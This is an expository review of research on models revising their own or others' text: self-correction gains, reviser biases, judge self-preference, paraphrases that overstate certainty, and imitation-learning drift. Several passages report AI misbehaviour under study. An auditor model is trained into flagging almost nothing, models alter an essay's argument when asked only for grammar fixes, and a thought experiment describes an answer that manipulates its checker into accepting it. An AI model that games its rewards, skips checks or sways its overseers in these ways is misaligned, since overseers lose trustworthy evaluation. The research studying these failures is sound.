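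### How far a model can improve by checking itself

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the benefit of an answer key a model can get from its own judgment. In the test puzzles and training puzzles, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who does which. Each model wrote a solution, criticised it and revised it. If the model judged the first version incorrect and the revision correct, the two became a training pair for DPO. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on pairs chosen with the answer key. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

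| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Trained on its own revisions | Trained with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion parameters | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained nothing from its own revisions, while the largest gained nearly as much as it did from the answer key. The researchers attribute the small models' difficulties to poor checking, because these models often failed to recognise correct solutions and made them incorrect.

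Repeating the process didn't close the gap. Three rounds of training on its own judgments, without revision, took the 4-billion-parameter model to 44.1%, while one such round followed by one with the answer key took it to 53.2%. Self-training made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on its first attempt but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, so it seemed to make the model more consistent without making it more capable. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also reports a plateau and suggests that the model's answers become too similar for choosing among them to help.

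The gains were smaller on other mathematics problems. After training on a broad set of questions, many of which had no answer a program could check, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on a standard test. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones.

Revising a draft can be worse than starting again. The simple model above assumes that a new attempt is independent of the old answer, but a language model revising its work usually has the old answer in its prompt. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate over successive rounds of revision, apparently because its earlier mistakes influenced its later attempts. When the same model solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily.

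A draft from a different model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five rounds of revision and found that a model revising its own work stopped benefiting almost immediately. Exchanging drafts between two models brought no sustained improvement either, even though the models made different mistakes on about 30% of the questions. The study recommends using the computing power for independent attempts or outside checks instead.

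### When checking stops being worthwhile

A reviser may be able to find the remaining errors and still stop looking for them. Agarwal and colleagues analyse an auditor that earns r_catch for each error it catches, loses r_false for each false alarm and pays r_check for each check. If a share p of the writer's answers is right, checking pays only while

p < (r_catch − r_check) / (r_catch + r_false).

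With a reward of 1 for catching an error, a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and a penalty of 0.1 for each check, the auditor should stop checking once 45% of the answers are right. So as the writer improves, the auditor loses the incentive to check, and the writer then has less incentive to be careful.

In one coding experiment, the writer improved under one fixed set of rewards, but partway through training the auditor was declining to object 99.7% of the time. Changing the rewards during training kept the auditor active and reduced incorrect programs from 62% of all responses to 29%. Part of that reduction came from the writer declining to answer more often, mostly on problems it would have got wrong.

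The researchers also propose having an outside judge check a random sample of the answers that the auditor doesn't flag, and penalising the auditor for any errors the judge finds. The auditor then can't avoid penalties by flagging nothing, but the scheme needs a judge who can recognise errors that the auditor missed.

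## Does the target inherit the reviser's biases?

The target does inherit the reviser's biases, and a bias too small to notice in a single round can determine most of the result. Suppose a reviser turns a plain sentence ornate 3% of the time and an ornate sentence plain 1% of the time. She leaves nearly every sentence alone, so she looks careful and neutral. By the formula given earlier for repeated revision, the share of ornate sentences settles at 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 75%, whatever the first draft looked like. Each round closes only 4% of the remaining gap, so a plain text is 25% ornate after 10 rounds and 65% after 50. A reviser with rates of 30% and 10% would end at the same 75%, but her text would be 69% ornate after five rounds.

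If a reviser changes ornate sentences less often than others, a model trained to minimise the reviser's edits would write only ornate sentences.

### How far a bias can move the end point

We can limit the damage by comparing the biased reviser with a sound one. Suppose the sound reviser closes at least a share γ of the remaining distance to her own end point each round, as in the contraction result described earlier. Suppose also that one round of biased revision gives a mix at most ε away from the one she would have produced from the same drafts. If the current mix is a distance D from her end point, a round of biased revision leaves a distance of at most

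(1 − γ) · D + ε.

The first term is the distance the sound reviser would have left, and the second is the bias. At the biased reviser's own end point, another round changes nothing, so D can be no larger than this expression. Rearranging gives

D ≤ ε / γ.

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, the two end points can differ by up to 0.2. If the sound reviser would end with 50% ornate sentences, the biased one could end with 70%.

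The opening example reaches the limit exactly. A sound reviser who makes each change 2% of the time ends at 50% ornate and closes 4% of the distance to that mix per round. The biased reviser's rates differ from these by one percentage point, which shifts the final mix by 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25, from 50% to 75% ornate. If the sound reviser instead makes each change 20% of the time, the same one-point bias gives rates of 21% and 19%, and the mix ends at 52.5% ornate. The bias therefore shifts the final mix ten times as far at the lower revision rate.

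Misra and colleagues simulate a weak user who is timid in this sense. If she had no bias, she would reach the same ideal text as the strong user, only more slowly, but a bias of fixed size could leave her further away from it.

A reviser's timidity does no extra harm if her biased edits become rarer in proportion to her other edits. A reviser with rates of 0.3% and 0.1% still ends at 75%. It is more worrying if she stops making real improvements but keeps her habits. For example, a busy manager might no longer check the dates in an email but still add an exclamation mark to the greeting.

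### Chains of learners

Research on how languages change reached a similar result. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, study a chain in which each person learns a language from sentences the previous person produced, then produces sentences for the next. Every learner starts with the same prior, P(h), which gives the probability of each possible language h before she has heard anything. After hearing sentences d, she updates it by Bayes' rule:

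P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d).

She then picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities, known as the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, over the generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever sentences the first learner heard.

To see why the chain stays at the prior once it gets there, suppose the current speaker's language follows the prior. Her sentences then have probability P(d), and the probability that the next learner picks h is

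Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible sets of sentences. The last step works because the probabilities of everything a speaker of h might say add up to 1.

For example, suppose learners start out 75% confident that people write ornately. Each reads one sentence, which indicates the previous writer's style correctly 90% of the time. A learner who follows a plain writer becomes ornate 32% of the time, and one who follows an ornate writer becomes plain 11% of the time. Over many generations, the chance that a writer is ornate therefore approaches 75%, the same as the learners' prior. Better evidence would slow this drift but not change where it ends, because every learner applies the prior again, while the original text enters only at the start.

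The proof requires that every learner has the same prior and samples a language from the posterior, and that the chain can get from any language to any other. If learners always choose the most probable language instead, the result depends on both the prior and how much each learner hears.

Revision works in much the same way when each reviser sees only the latest version and brings the same tastes to it. *Mutation Without Variation*, a 2026 paper on programs rewritten by language models, describes an earlier experiment in which models passed texts along a chain, and the texts' toxicity, positivity and difficulty each moved towards a stable level.

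The analogy is much weaker for what a text is about. If a reviser always returns a particular draft unchanged, the chain stays at that draft, which the theorem assumes can't happen. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 polish abstracts at temperature 0, the first round changed about 6% of the text on average and later rounds changed very little, so the abstracts still described 50 different papers. A reviser may also see the prompt in every round, so the original request keeps influencing the result. Some chains also never settled during testing. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over 50 rounds of rephrasing, some texts kept drifting and others entered short cycles.

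### What language models do to other people's writing

When a model rewords a text, it can also change how certain the text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report mentioned lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

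Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical annotator's did. Between 38% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific sentences differed from the original in how certain they sounded. Across both kinds of text, most models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it.

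Repeated revision made this worse for the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain hardly changed. For the scientific sentences, most of the shift came in the first round. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words, so later rounds had more left to remove, although Belem and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause of the difference.

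Models also change what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

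The students' revisions were small and changed the essays' meaning in many different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and produced essays unlike any the students had written. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

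Larger edits aren't necessarily worse, since students may revise less than they should. The shared direction of the edits is better evidence of bias than their size, because students responding to the same comments revised in different directions.

In a separate trial, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy AI users than among people without access to AI. But people with access chose how much to use it, so some of this difference may have existed before the trial.

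*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports a similar levelling in research abstracts, which carried weaker traces of their writers' native languages after a model rewrote them. The drop was larger than the difference between abstracts written before and after language models came into use. The paper describes this result as an upper limit, because researchers don't usually have a model rewrite every abstract in full.

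Revision can also increase variety, depending on who does it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed short stories along chains with separate stages for planning, writing, reviewing and revising. A person or GPT-4 Turbo did each stage, and reviewing and revising happened twice. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt, averaged 0.53 for all-human chains and 0.19 for all-AI chains. The table shows chains in which people did only one job and the AI did the rest.

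| People's only job | Change in diversity, first draft to final version | Diversity of final versions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Writing the first draft | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| Revising | +0.23 | 0.40 |

AI revision made people's stories more alike, and human revision made the AI's stories more varied. In each case, two rounds of revision moved the similarity among stories towards the level typical of the reviser. When people only reviewed the drafts and the AI did the revising, the final stories were about as similar as those from all-AI chains.

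Judging one story at a time would not reveal this loss. Raters gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.1 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.4, so training on those ratings would favour the more uniform stories.

The raters also tended to give longer stories higher scores. The correlation was 0.18, too weak to matter much in any one comparison, and Li and colleagues corrected for it before comparing the chains. A training process that used the raw scores would reward longer stories.

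### When a model favours its own style

If the same model writes and revises, its biases affect both steps. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that models' bias towards their own output grew as they revised it. Their revisions became more fluent without improving in quality. GPT-4 and Gemini initially underrated translations from other systems, but scored them more favourably after paraphrasing them.

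*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds the same bias in answers to medical questions. Every model that judged the answers ranked its own higher than the other judges did. Removing the scoring guide did not weaken the bias. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase.

The judges therefore seem to favour a writing style more than a name. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting the answers in another style cut Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference score from 18.7% to 7.2%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the bias but not all of it.

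In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style as a factor by having models judge selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. When the researchers added labels, the judges scored selections labelled as their own higher and those labelled as another's lower, even when the labels were false.

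Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgment. A model that gets a hard question wrong may miss the same mistake in any answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures bias by taking how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer and subtracting how often it chooses a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

The bias also depends on whether an edit can be checked. There is less room for taste in meeting a word limit than in choosing the tone of an email. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model accepted program-verified corrections to its own draft less often than a model that hadn't written the draft. Across four models, this effect was weak or absent.

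### People who edit a machine's draft

Translators have long corrected machine translations instead of starting from the original text. The concern is that the result stays closer to the machine's version than a fresh translation would be. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether the same happens in personal writing, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Their 81 participants wrote some pieces alone. For others, they edited drafts from OpenAI's o4-mini and were told to make them match their own style.

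Editing brought the drafts closer in style to the participants' own writing, as measured by a model of stylistic similarity. But the edited texts were still closer to the AI's style than to the participants'. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled the same person's unaided writing.

The participants rated the edited texts just as true to their style as the ones they had written alone. They may have missed the remaining traces of the AI, or noticed them and not cared. The style model may also count features that people don't consider part of their style, since its scores correlated only weakly with the participants' ratings (0.24). Each person's edited and unaided texts were also for different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

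Under a definition based on unchanged outputs, the writer's biases can therefore survive as well as the reviser's. A reviser who accepts anything close enough to her own style could stop at many different versions, and the first draft determines which one she reaches. Li and colleagues' revisers kept less closely to the drafts and often removed or transformed parts of the plot, perhaps because the instructions asked them to add their own creativity. Even so, their final stories were less varied than those from all-human chains.

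### What might reduce the bias

Using several revisers helps if their biases point in different directions. If the reviser from the opening example alternates with one who has the opposite rates, the mix settles close to 50% ornate. Who revised last matters more when the revisers make changes more often. If the first turns plain text ornate 30% of the time and ornate text plain 10% of the time, and the second has the reverse rates, the text settles at 56% ornate after the first reviser's turn and 44% after the second's.

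Li and colleagues tested chains in which people and AI revised stories, and people added the most variety when they revised last. Those stories also had the lowest average creativity rating of the mixed chains, 4.5, but the differences between those chains could have been due to chance.

A panel of models is less promising, because models from different companies can share biases. The three that Abdulhai and colleagues tested came from different companies and still moved the essays in the same direction. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies panels of judges that never score their own outputs, cites earlier evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

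Another option is to tell the reviser which bias to avoid. Belem and colleagues told their models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty. Increases in certainty became about as common as decreases, which largely removed the overall bias. However, 40% of scientific paraphrases still changed the degree of certainty, down from 51%.

Developers could also require a reason for every edit. In the opening example, if the reviser couldn't justify two thirds of her changes from plain to ornate and dropped them, her rates would both be 1% and the mix would settle at 50% ornate. If she dropped half of her changes in each direction, it would still settle at 75% ornate. The requirement could do harm if it discouraged useful edits more than habitual ones, because she would edit less without being less biased. A language model can also produce a plausible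 reason for almost any edit.

None of these studies tested whether requiring reasons reduces bias. The closest work, *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026), proposes a score that separates changing position because of new evidence or arguments from giving in to pressure. In a small test on questions where people's values conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view and scored poorly on the quality of their reasons for doing so. The score measures the problem, but someone still has to decide which reasons are good.

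Comparing the reviser's final text with what she writes unaided has worked better, at least for detecting bias. Baumler and colleagues and Abdulhai and colleagues both used this comparison to find shifts that asking the reviser for more edits might have missed, because she was already satisfied. Neither study used it to train a model. Doing so would also take a lot of work, since people would have to keep writing some texts without help. And a difference from someone's unaided writing isn't always a fault. After trying both writing alone and editing an AI's draft, 58 of Baumler and colleagues' 81 participants said they would rather edit a draft in future, 20 would rather write alone, and 3 would use the draft as it was.

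## Which bad outputs would a reviser leave unchanged?

A reviser may leave a bad output unchanged because she has stopped changing anything, because it contains nothing she objects to, because she can't fix a fault she knows about, or because it influences her to accept it. These cases, all degenerate fixed points, need different remedies, but the unchanged draft looks the same in each.

### Revisers that learn to change nothing

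Training meant to make a model a better reviser can instead teach it to leave drafts unchanged without checking them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition mathematics problems and then review its own answers. They told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found, without revealing whether the answer was right.

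Before training, the review spoiled more answers than it corrected. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on pairs in which a correct answer followed an incorrect one, and it spoiled far fewer correct answers. To reduce these errors further, they added pairs in which both answers were correct, but the model then stopped correcting its mistakes too. The table also includes SCoRe, the method they developed in response. All figures are shares of the 500 test problems.

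| Training | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with pairs of correct answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

With the added pairs, reviewed answers are right 55% of the time, the same as unreviewed ones, so knowing that an answer was reviewed doesn't help us judge whether it is right.

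Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for being right on the second attempt, both attempts improved together, and before long the model rarely changed its answer. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward by improving a poor first answer or by giving its best answer immediately and repeating it. Kumar and colleagues argue that only the first strategy carries over to new problems, but both earn the same reward in training.

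SCoRe changes the training in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's. The model can't earn more by writing better first answers, so it has to learn to improve them. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, r₁ and r₂, of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of

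α · (r₂ − r₁).

With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for giving the right answer twice, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

A model that gets more reward for making a mistake and fixing it than for being right twice might learn to make mistakes on purpose. There is no sign that this happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus for corrections. The bonus raised accuracy after review from 62.6% to 64.4%. Leaving out the first stage of training lowered it to 61.4%.

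SCoRe's reviser corrects 14.5% of the wrong answers it reviews, compared with 9.5% for the original model, but it still leaves most of them wrong.

A model may also never edit because its training included no mistakes. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, study models that start with a row of blanks and fill in several tokens at a time. In the standard version, a token is final once the model has written it. The researchers taught a small model to reconsider its tokens by replacing some correct tokens in its training texts with plausible errors that the model itself had generated. When they trained it without these errors, the model made no edits on a test of school mathematics problems, however many tokens it filled in at once.

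### Outputs with nothing to object to

A reviser who only looks for faults will favour outputs with little in them. Suppose each sentence of an email has a 2% chance of containing something the manager would change. She will leave a five-sentence email unchanged about 90% of the time and a thirty-sentence email only about 55%. A model trained to avoid edits can therefore do better by leaving out useful sentences, and would do best by writing nothing.

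A reviser that checks only for harm would also leave refusals and vague answers unchanged. In the Constitutional AI experiments described earlier, each further revision scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a vague answer that its reviser left unchanged. The reviser compares a draft with written principles, explains its judgment and then keeps or revises the draft. In the example, the draft answers a question about which phone to buy by saying that the best choice depends on needs and budget, naming three popular makes and recommending that the user consult other sources. The reviser kept it because it was balanced, suitably cautious and open about coming from an AI.

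Another draft was a two-sentence refusal to help with separatist activities. This time the reviser asked for changes, because the draft suggested no peaceful, lawful alternatives. The relevant principles required informed advice and adapting to the user's purpose. The phone answer could have failed on the same grounds, since it does little to help the user choose. In training, the researchers drew 8 to 15 principles at random for each prompt. Some vague answers may therefore be left unchanged because none of the principles drawn requires substance.

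Including such principles seems to help. Bell and colleagues trained models to do this kind of review themselves. The trained models refused about as often as before but gave fewer blunt refusals, meaning ones with no explanation or alternative. Blunt refusals made up 7.5% of the trained models' refusals, compared with 18.1% when the original models had the principles in their prompts. On the general principles held back for testing, however, 34% of the trained models' refusals were blunt.

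### Faults the reviser knows about and can't fix

A reviser can have a complete list of a draft's faults and still return the draft unchanged. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. After each draft, a program lists every requirement that the text doesn't meet, and a model revises the text. A run ends when a draft meets all the requirements or after eight revisions.

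The researchers tested 19 models on 480 cases in each of three task families. The exact-length tasks require a text of a set length, from 10 to 500 words, that includes three to five given words or phrases. The lexical tasks require particular words, in some cases at set positions or at the ends of sentences. The compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either ban certain words or limit the length of each sentence. The table shows how often six of the models succeeded.

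| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |
| Average of all 19 | 42.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% | 55.5% |

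On the exact-length tasks, these gaps come mostly from revision. GPT-5.6 Sol met the requirements in 5% of its first drafts and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.5%. When Jiang and colleagues had different models revise the same 240 drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85% of cases and GLM-4 9B in 8%. Model size doesn't explain the gaps, since Llama 3.1 8B did far better on exact length than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters.

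A run stops at the first success, so any draft the model repeats is one the program has already rejected. Most failed runs contained such repeats.

| Task family | Failed runs | Repeated an earlier draft | Ended with the same draft three times | Ended in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 5,272 | 84.8% | 55.4% | 13.6% |
| Lexical | 4,805 | 78.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |
| Compositional | 2,093 | 90.2% | 71.2% | 8.2% |

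In 6,761 of the 12,170 failed runs, the model ended by producing the same text three times in a row, even though it had a correct and complete list of the text's faults.

One problem is that some models barely respond to requests for small changes. In another experiment, the researchers kept the draft the same and varied how many words the model had to add or remove. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero for every request tested between removing 10 words and adding 20. Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words when asked to shorten a text, and added too few when asked to lengthen one.

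Repetition is also a sign that later revisions will fail. Jiang and colleagues studied exact-length runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions. After adjusting for how far each draft was from its target, they estimated that the odds of later success for a run with only repeats were about 5% of those for a run with none. Repetition may not cause the failure, since both may come from a fault the model can't fix.

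Extra rounds of revision rarely helped. The researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, and 10 of those were from Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 exceeded the model's context window.

They also tried deleting all earlier drafts and feedback, keeping only the task, the current draft and its list of faults. In exact-length runs where Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had started to repeat itself, this raised the chance that the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Final success rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 22%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8%. With some other models and tasks, deleting the history made repetition more likely.

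The strongest models have almost solved this problem on tasks like these. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 3 of 1,440 runs. But most writing doesn't come with an exact list of faults, and some tasks may still be too hard for all the available revisers. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own programs, found that whether a model recovers depends overwhelmingly on the task. If so, replacing a stuck reviser with another strong model may not help much.

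### Whether settled texts are better

When a model polishes a text until it stops changing, the final version may be good or may simply suit the model's habits. In the polishing experiment by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave ten abstracts scores out of 5 before polishing, after one round and after ten rounds. The average score rose from 4.0 to 4.7 to 5.0 for clarity, from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0 for conciseness, and from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0 for scientific style.

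So quality rose as the revisions got smaller, at least in Gemini's opinion. But most of the gains in conciseness and style came after the first round, when GPT-5.5 was changing very little. Small edits may matter more than their size suggests, but Gemini may also have exaggerated small differences because it was comparing the three versions directly. No human experts checked the results.

A more basic limitation is that every abstract settled by the looser of the two tests, so settling can't distinguish good abstracts from bad ones. They all came from papers accepted by a leading conference. The researchers also instructed GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and the meaning of every statement, so a reviser that followed these instructions would have polished the wording of any false claim but kept the claim.

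Wang and colleagues measured whether repeated paraphrases kept the original meaning, but not whether they were well written. Models that alternated more regularly between two versions tended to preserve the meaning better. As the paraphrases settled, they became more predictable, even to a model that hadn't written them. This helps explain why the texts settle, but a predictable text can still be badly written.

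They tested usefulness only indirectly, by adding paraphrases to the training data for a program that sorts news stories by topic. Without paraphrases, the program was right 83.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.8% when they chose the most predictable paraphrase in each round, and to 84.4% when they chose the least predictable, so the texts that had settled less helped slightly more.

### Answers that get themselves accepted

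An output can also survive because reading it changes the reviser's judgment. In a comment on Christiano's essay about HCH, a setup in which a person can consult copies of himself, cousin_it pointed out that a process defined as a fixed point probably has many fixed points, and that some might be strange. For example, HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person using it into returning the same answer. Or it could be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. cousin_it also asked whether a practical approximation would lead to the right fixed point.

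Suppose a machine M gives the universal answer to every question, and reading that answer always makes Hugh return it. If Hugh always consults M, he answers exactly as M does, so M satisfies the definition just as well as the HCH that Christiano wanted.

Christiano replied that someone has to do the work of ruling out any bad solution, and that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

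Requiring every chain of questions to end leaves only one HCH and rules out M. If Hugh gives a universal answer only because he read it somewhere else, there is no first place it could have come from.

One copy of Hugh could still come up with such an answer while working on an ordinary question, and the answer would then spread to every copy that relied on that copy. The argument also assumes that Hugh keeps splitting hard questions into simpler ones, whatever answers he gets from the machine.

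The universal answer is a thought experiment, but a milder version of the problem could arise with any reviser. Training that rewards a model whenever its reviser makes no changes will reinforce whatever leads her to accept the text, whether that is the text's quality or some effect it has on her. Asking her whether she is satisfied won't reveal the difference, because she is satisfied either way.

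### Asking for a decision to keep or revise

One safeguard is to make the reviser decide explicitly whether to keep each draft and explain why. A developer can then check whether the reasons make sense, which is impossible if a draft comes back unchanged without an explanation.

Bell and colleagues trained five models to write a draft, decide whether it needed revision, and revise it if so. A language model judged how well the final answers followed principles not used in training. It preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 67% to 87% of comparisons. The original models had followed a similar process using prompts alone.

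But the trained models hardly ever kept a draft. Across the four models with published figures, the trained versions revised 96.7% of the time on average, compared with 57.2% for the original versions. The trained version of Qwen 3.8 27B revised every draft.

The reward system probably explains much of this. A revision that the judge preferred to the draft earned a reward, with a bonus if the draft was also better than the original model's answer. A worse revision received a penalty. Keeping the draft earned nothing on this part of the score, so a model that kept a good draft gave up the chance of a reward. Some of the extra revision may have been justified, because many of the prompts were meant to provoke bad answers.

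SCoRe avoids this problem because a program checks answers against the correct one, so a model that keeps a correct answer still earns the reward. For open-ended writing, developers could have the model attempt several revisions and reward it for keeping the draft if none of them is better. Bell and colleagues didn't test this.

### Training a reviser on what to retain

A reviser also has to learn what to leave alone. Zheng and colleagues trained their small model to replace the planted errors and keep the correct tokens around them. When it filled in eight tokens at a time, the model solved 44.1% of school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs, but only 7.5% without the training on correct tokens.

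The version without this training must have made worse edits, and one or two wrong tokens are enough to break a short program. It also made more edits, 2.3 per answer compared with 1.3, but the number of edits doesn't explain the gap. Another version, which hadn't learned which blanks to fill first, also made 2.3 edits per answer and solved 32.8%.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to teach their model what to retain by adding pairs of correct answers, but the model stopped correcting anything. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues mixed errors and correct tokens in the same text. A model that changed either everything or nothing would do badly in that training.

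The timing of edits matters too. In a separate comparison, the model solved 19.0% of problems when it couldn't edit, 26.5% when it could edit at any time, and 30.6% when it could edit only after 90% of the text was in place. Earlier, it may not have had enough of the program to identify which tokens were wrong.

### Checking outputs and testing revisers

An external check, such as a program that counts words, doesn't depend on the reviser's attention or opinion. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, such a program correctly rejected all 6,761 drafts that the models had stopped changing. Those drafts would not count as good if an output had to pass this kind of check as well as survive revision.

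However, rejecting a draft doesn't fix it, and a program checks only the requirements written into it. A text of the right length with all the required phrases would pass the exact-length check even if it made no sense. Developers who train against the check alone may get such text.

When no program can check the output, developers can test the reviser instead. They can plant faults in some drafts, mix these with sound drafts, and measure how often the reviser changes each kind. A reviser who has stopped editing will miss the planted faults, and one who edits too much will change the sound drafts.

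Test results depend on which faults the reviser is given. Kumar and colleagues had their coding models repair faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. The model trained with SCoRe repaired 60.6% of them and the one fine-tuned on corrections repaired 59.8%, so the two looked about equally good. But when each model reviewed its own programs on a different set of problems, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points with SCoRe and fell by 1.8 with fine-tuning. Similarly, in mathematics, fine-tuning made the model better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

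Suppose half of all drafts are flawed, and the manager leaves 90% of the sound ones unchanged. If she catches 80% of planted faults, we would expect 18% of her unchanged drafts to be flawed. But if she catches only 40% of the faults the writer really makes, the true figure is 40%.

Planted faults should therefore resemble the writer's own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues took their planted errors from the model's own predictions, and developers could do the same with a writer's past drafts, but someone would first have to recognise the mistakes. If a flawed output can persuade anyone who reads it, the people choosing the test cases will probably class it as sound.

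## Does the target still track what people want when conditions change?

Planted faults can mislead developers because a writer's mistakes change as it learns. The target can mislead them too, because they collect revisions under one set of conditions and use the trained model under another. The drafts, prompts or people may be different, and the system may have changed what those people like.

### Drafts that nobody has corrected

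A log of edits records how people corrected the original model's drafts. A model trained on the log writes different drafts, which may have faults that nobody has corrected yet. This is probably part of why the DPO models trained by Misra and colleagues repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The log contained only edits to the original model's drafts, so it offered little evidence that users would object to such repetition.

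Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this problem for systems that learn to drive or play games by imitating an expert. If the learner makes the wrong choice in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may lead to situations the expert never encountered, for which the learner has no training. They cite an example in which each output depends on the one before. An error rate of 1% in training leads to about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, because a wrong output makes the next ones wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it.

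Their remedy, called DAgger, has the expert correct the learner in the situations the learner gets itself into:

1. Record what the expert does, and train a first learner to imitate it.
2. Let the learner act, and have the expert say what the right choice would have been in each situation it reaches.
3. Add these corrections to all the earlier data, train a new learner on everything, and repeat from step 2.

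The extra cost over T steps is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the learner steers a car onto the grass and the expert can get back on the road in a few steps, u is small. If the car goes over a cliff, the mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, so u is about as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

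A person editing a finished email can usually recover from a wrong sentence by deleting it. Choi and colleagues point out that a language model writing one token at a time can't delete what it has written and has to continue from it, so an early mistake may lead to more.

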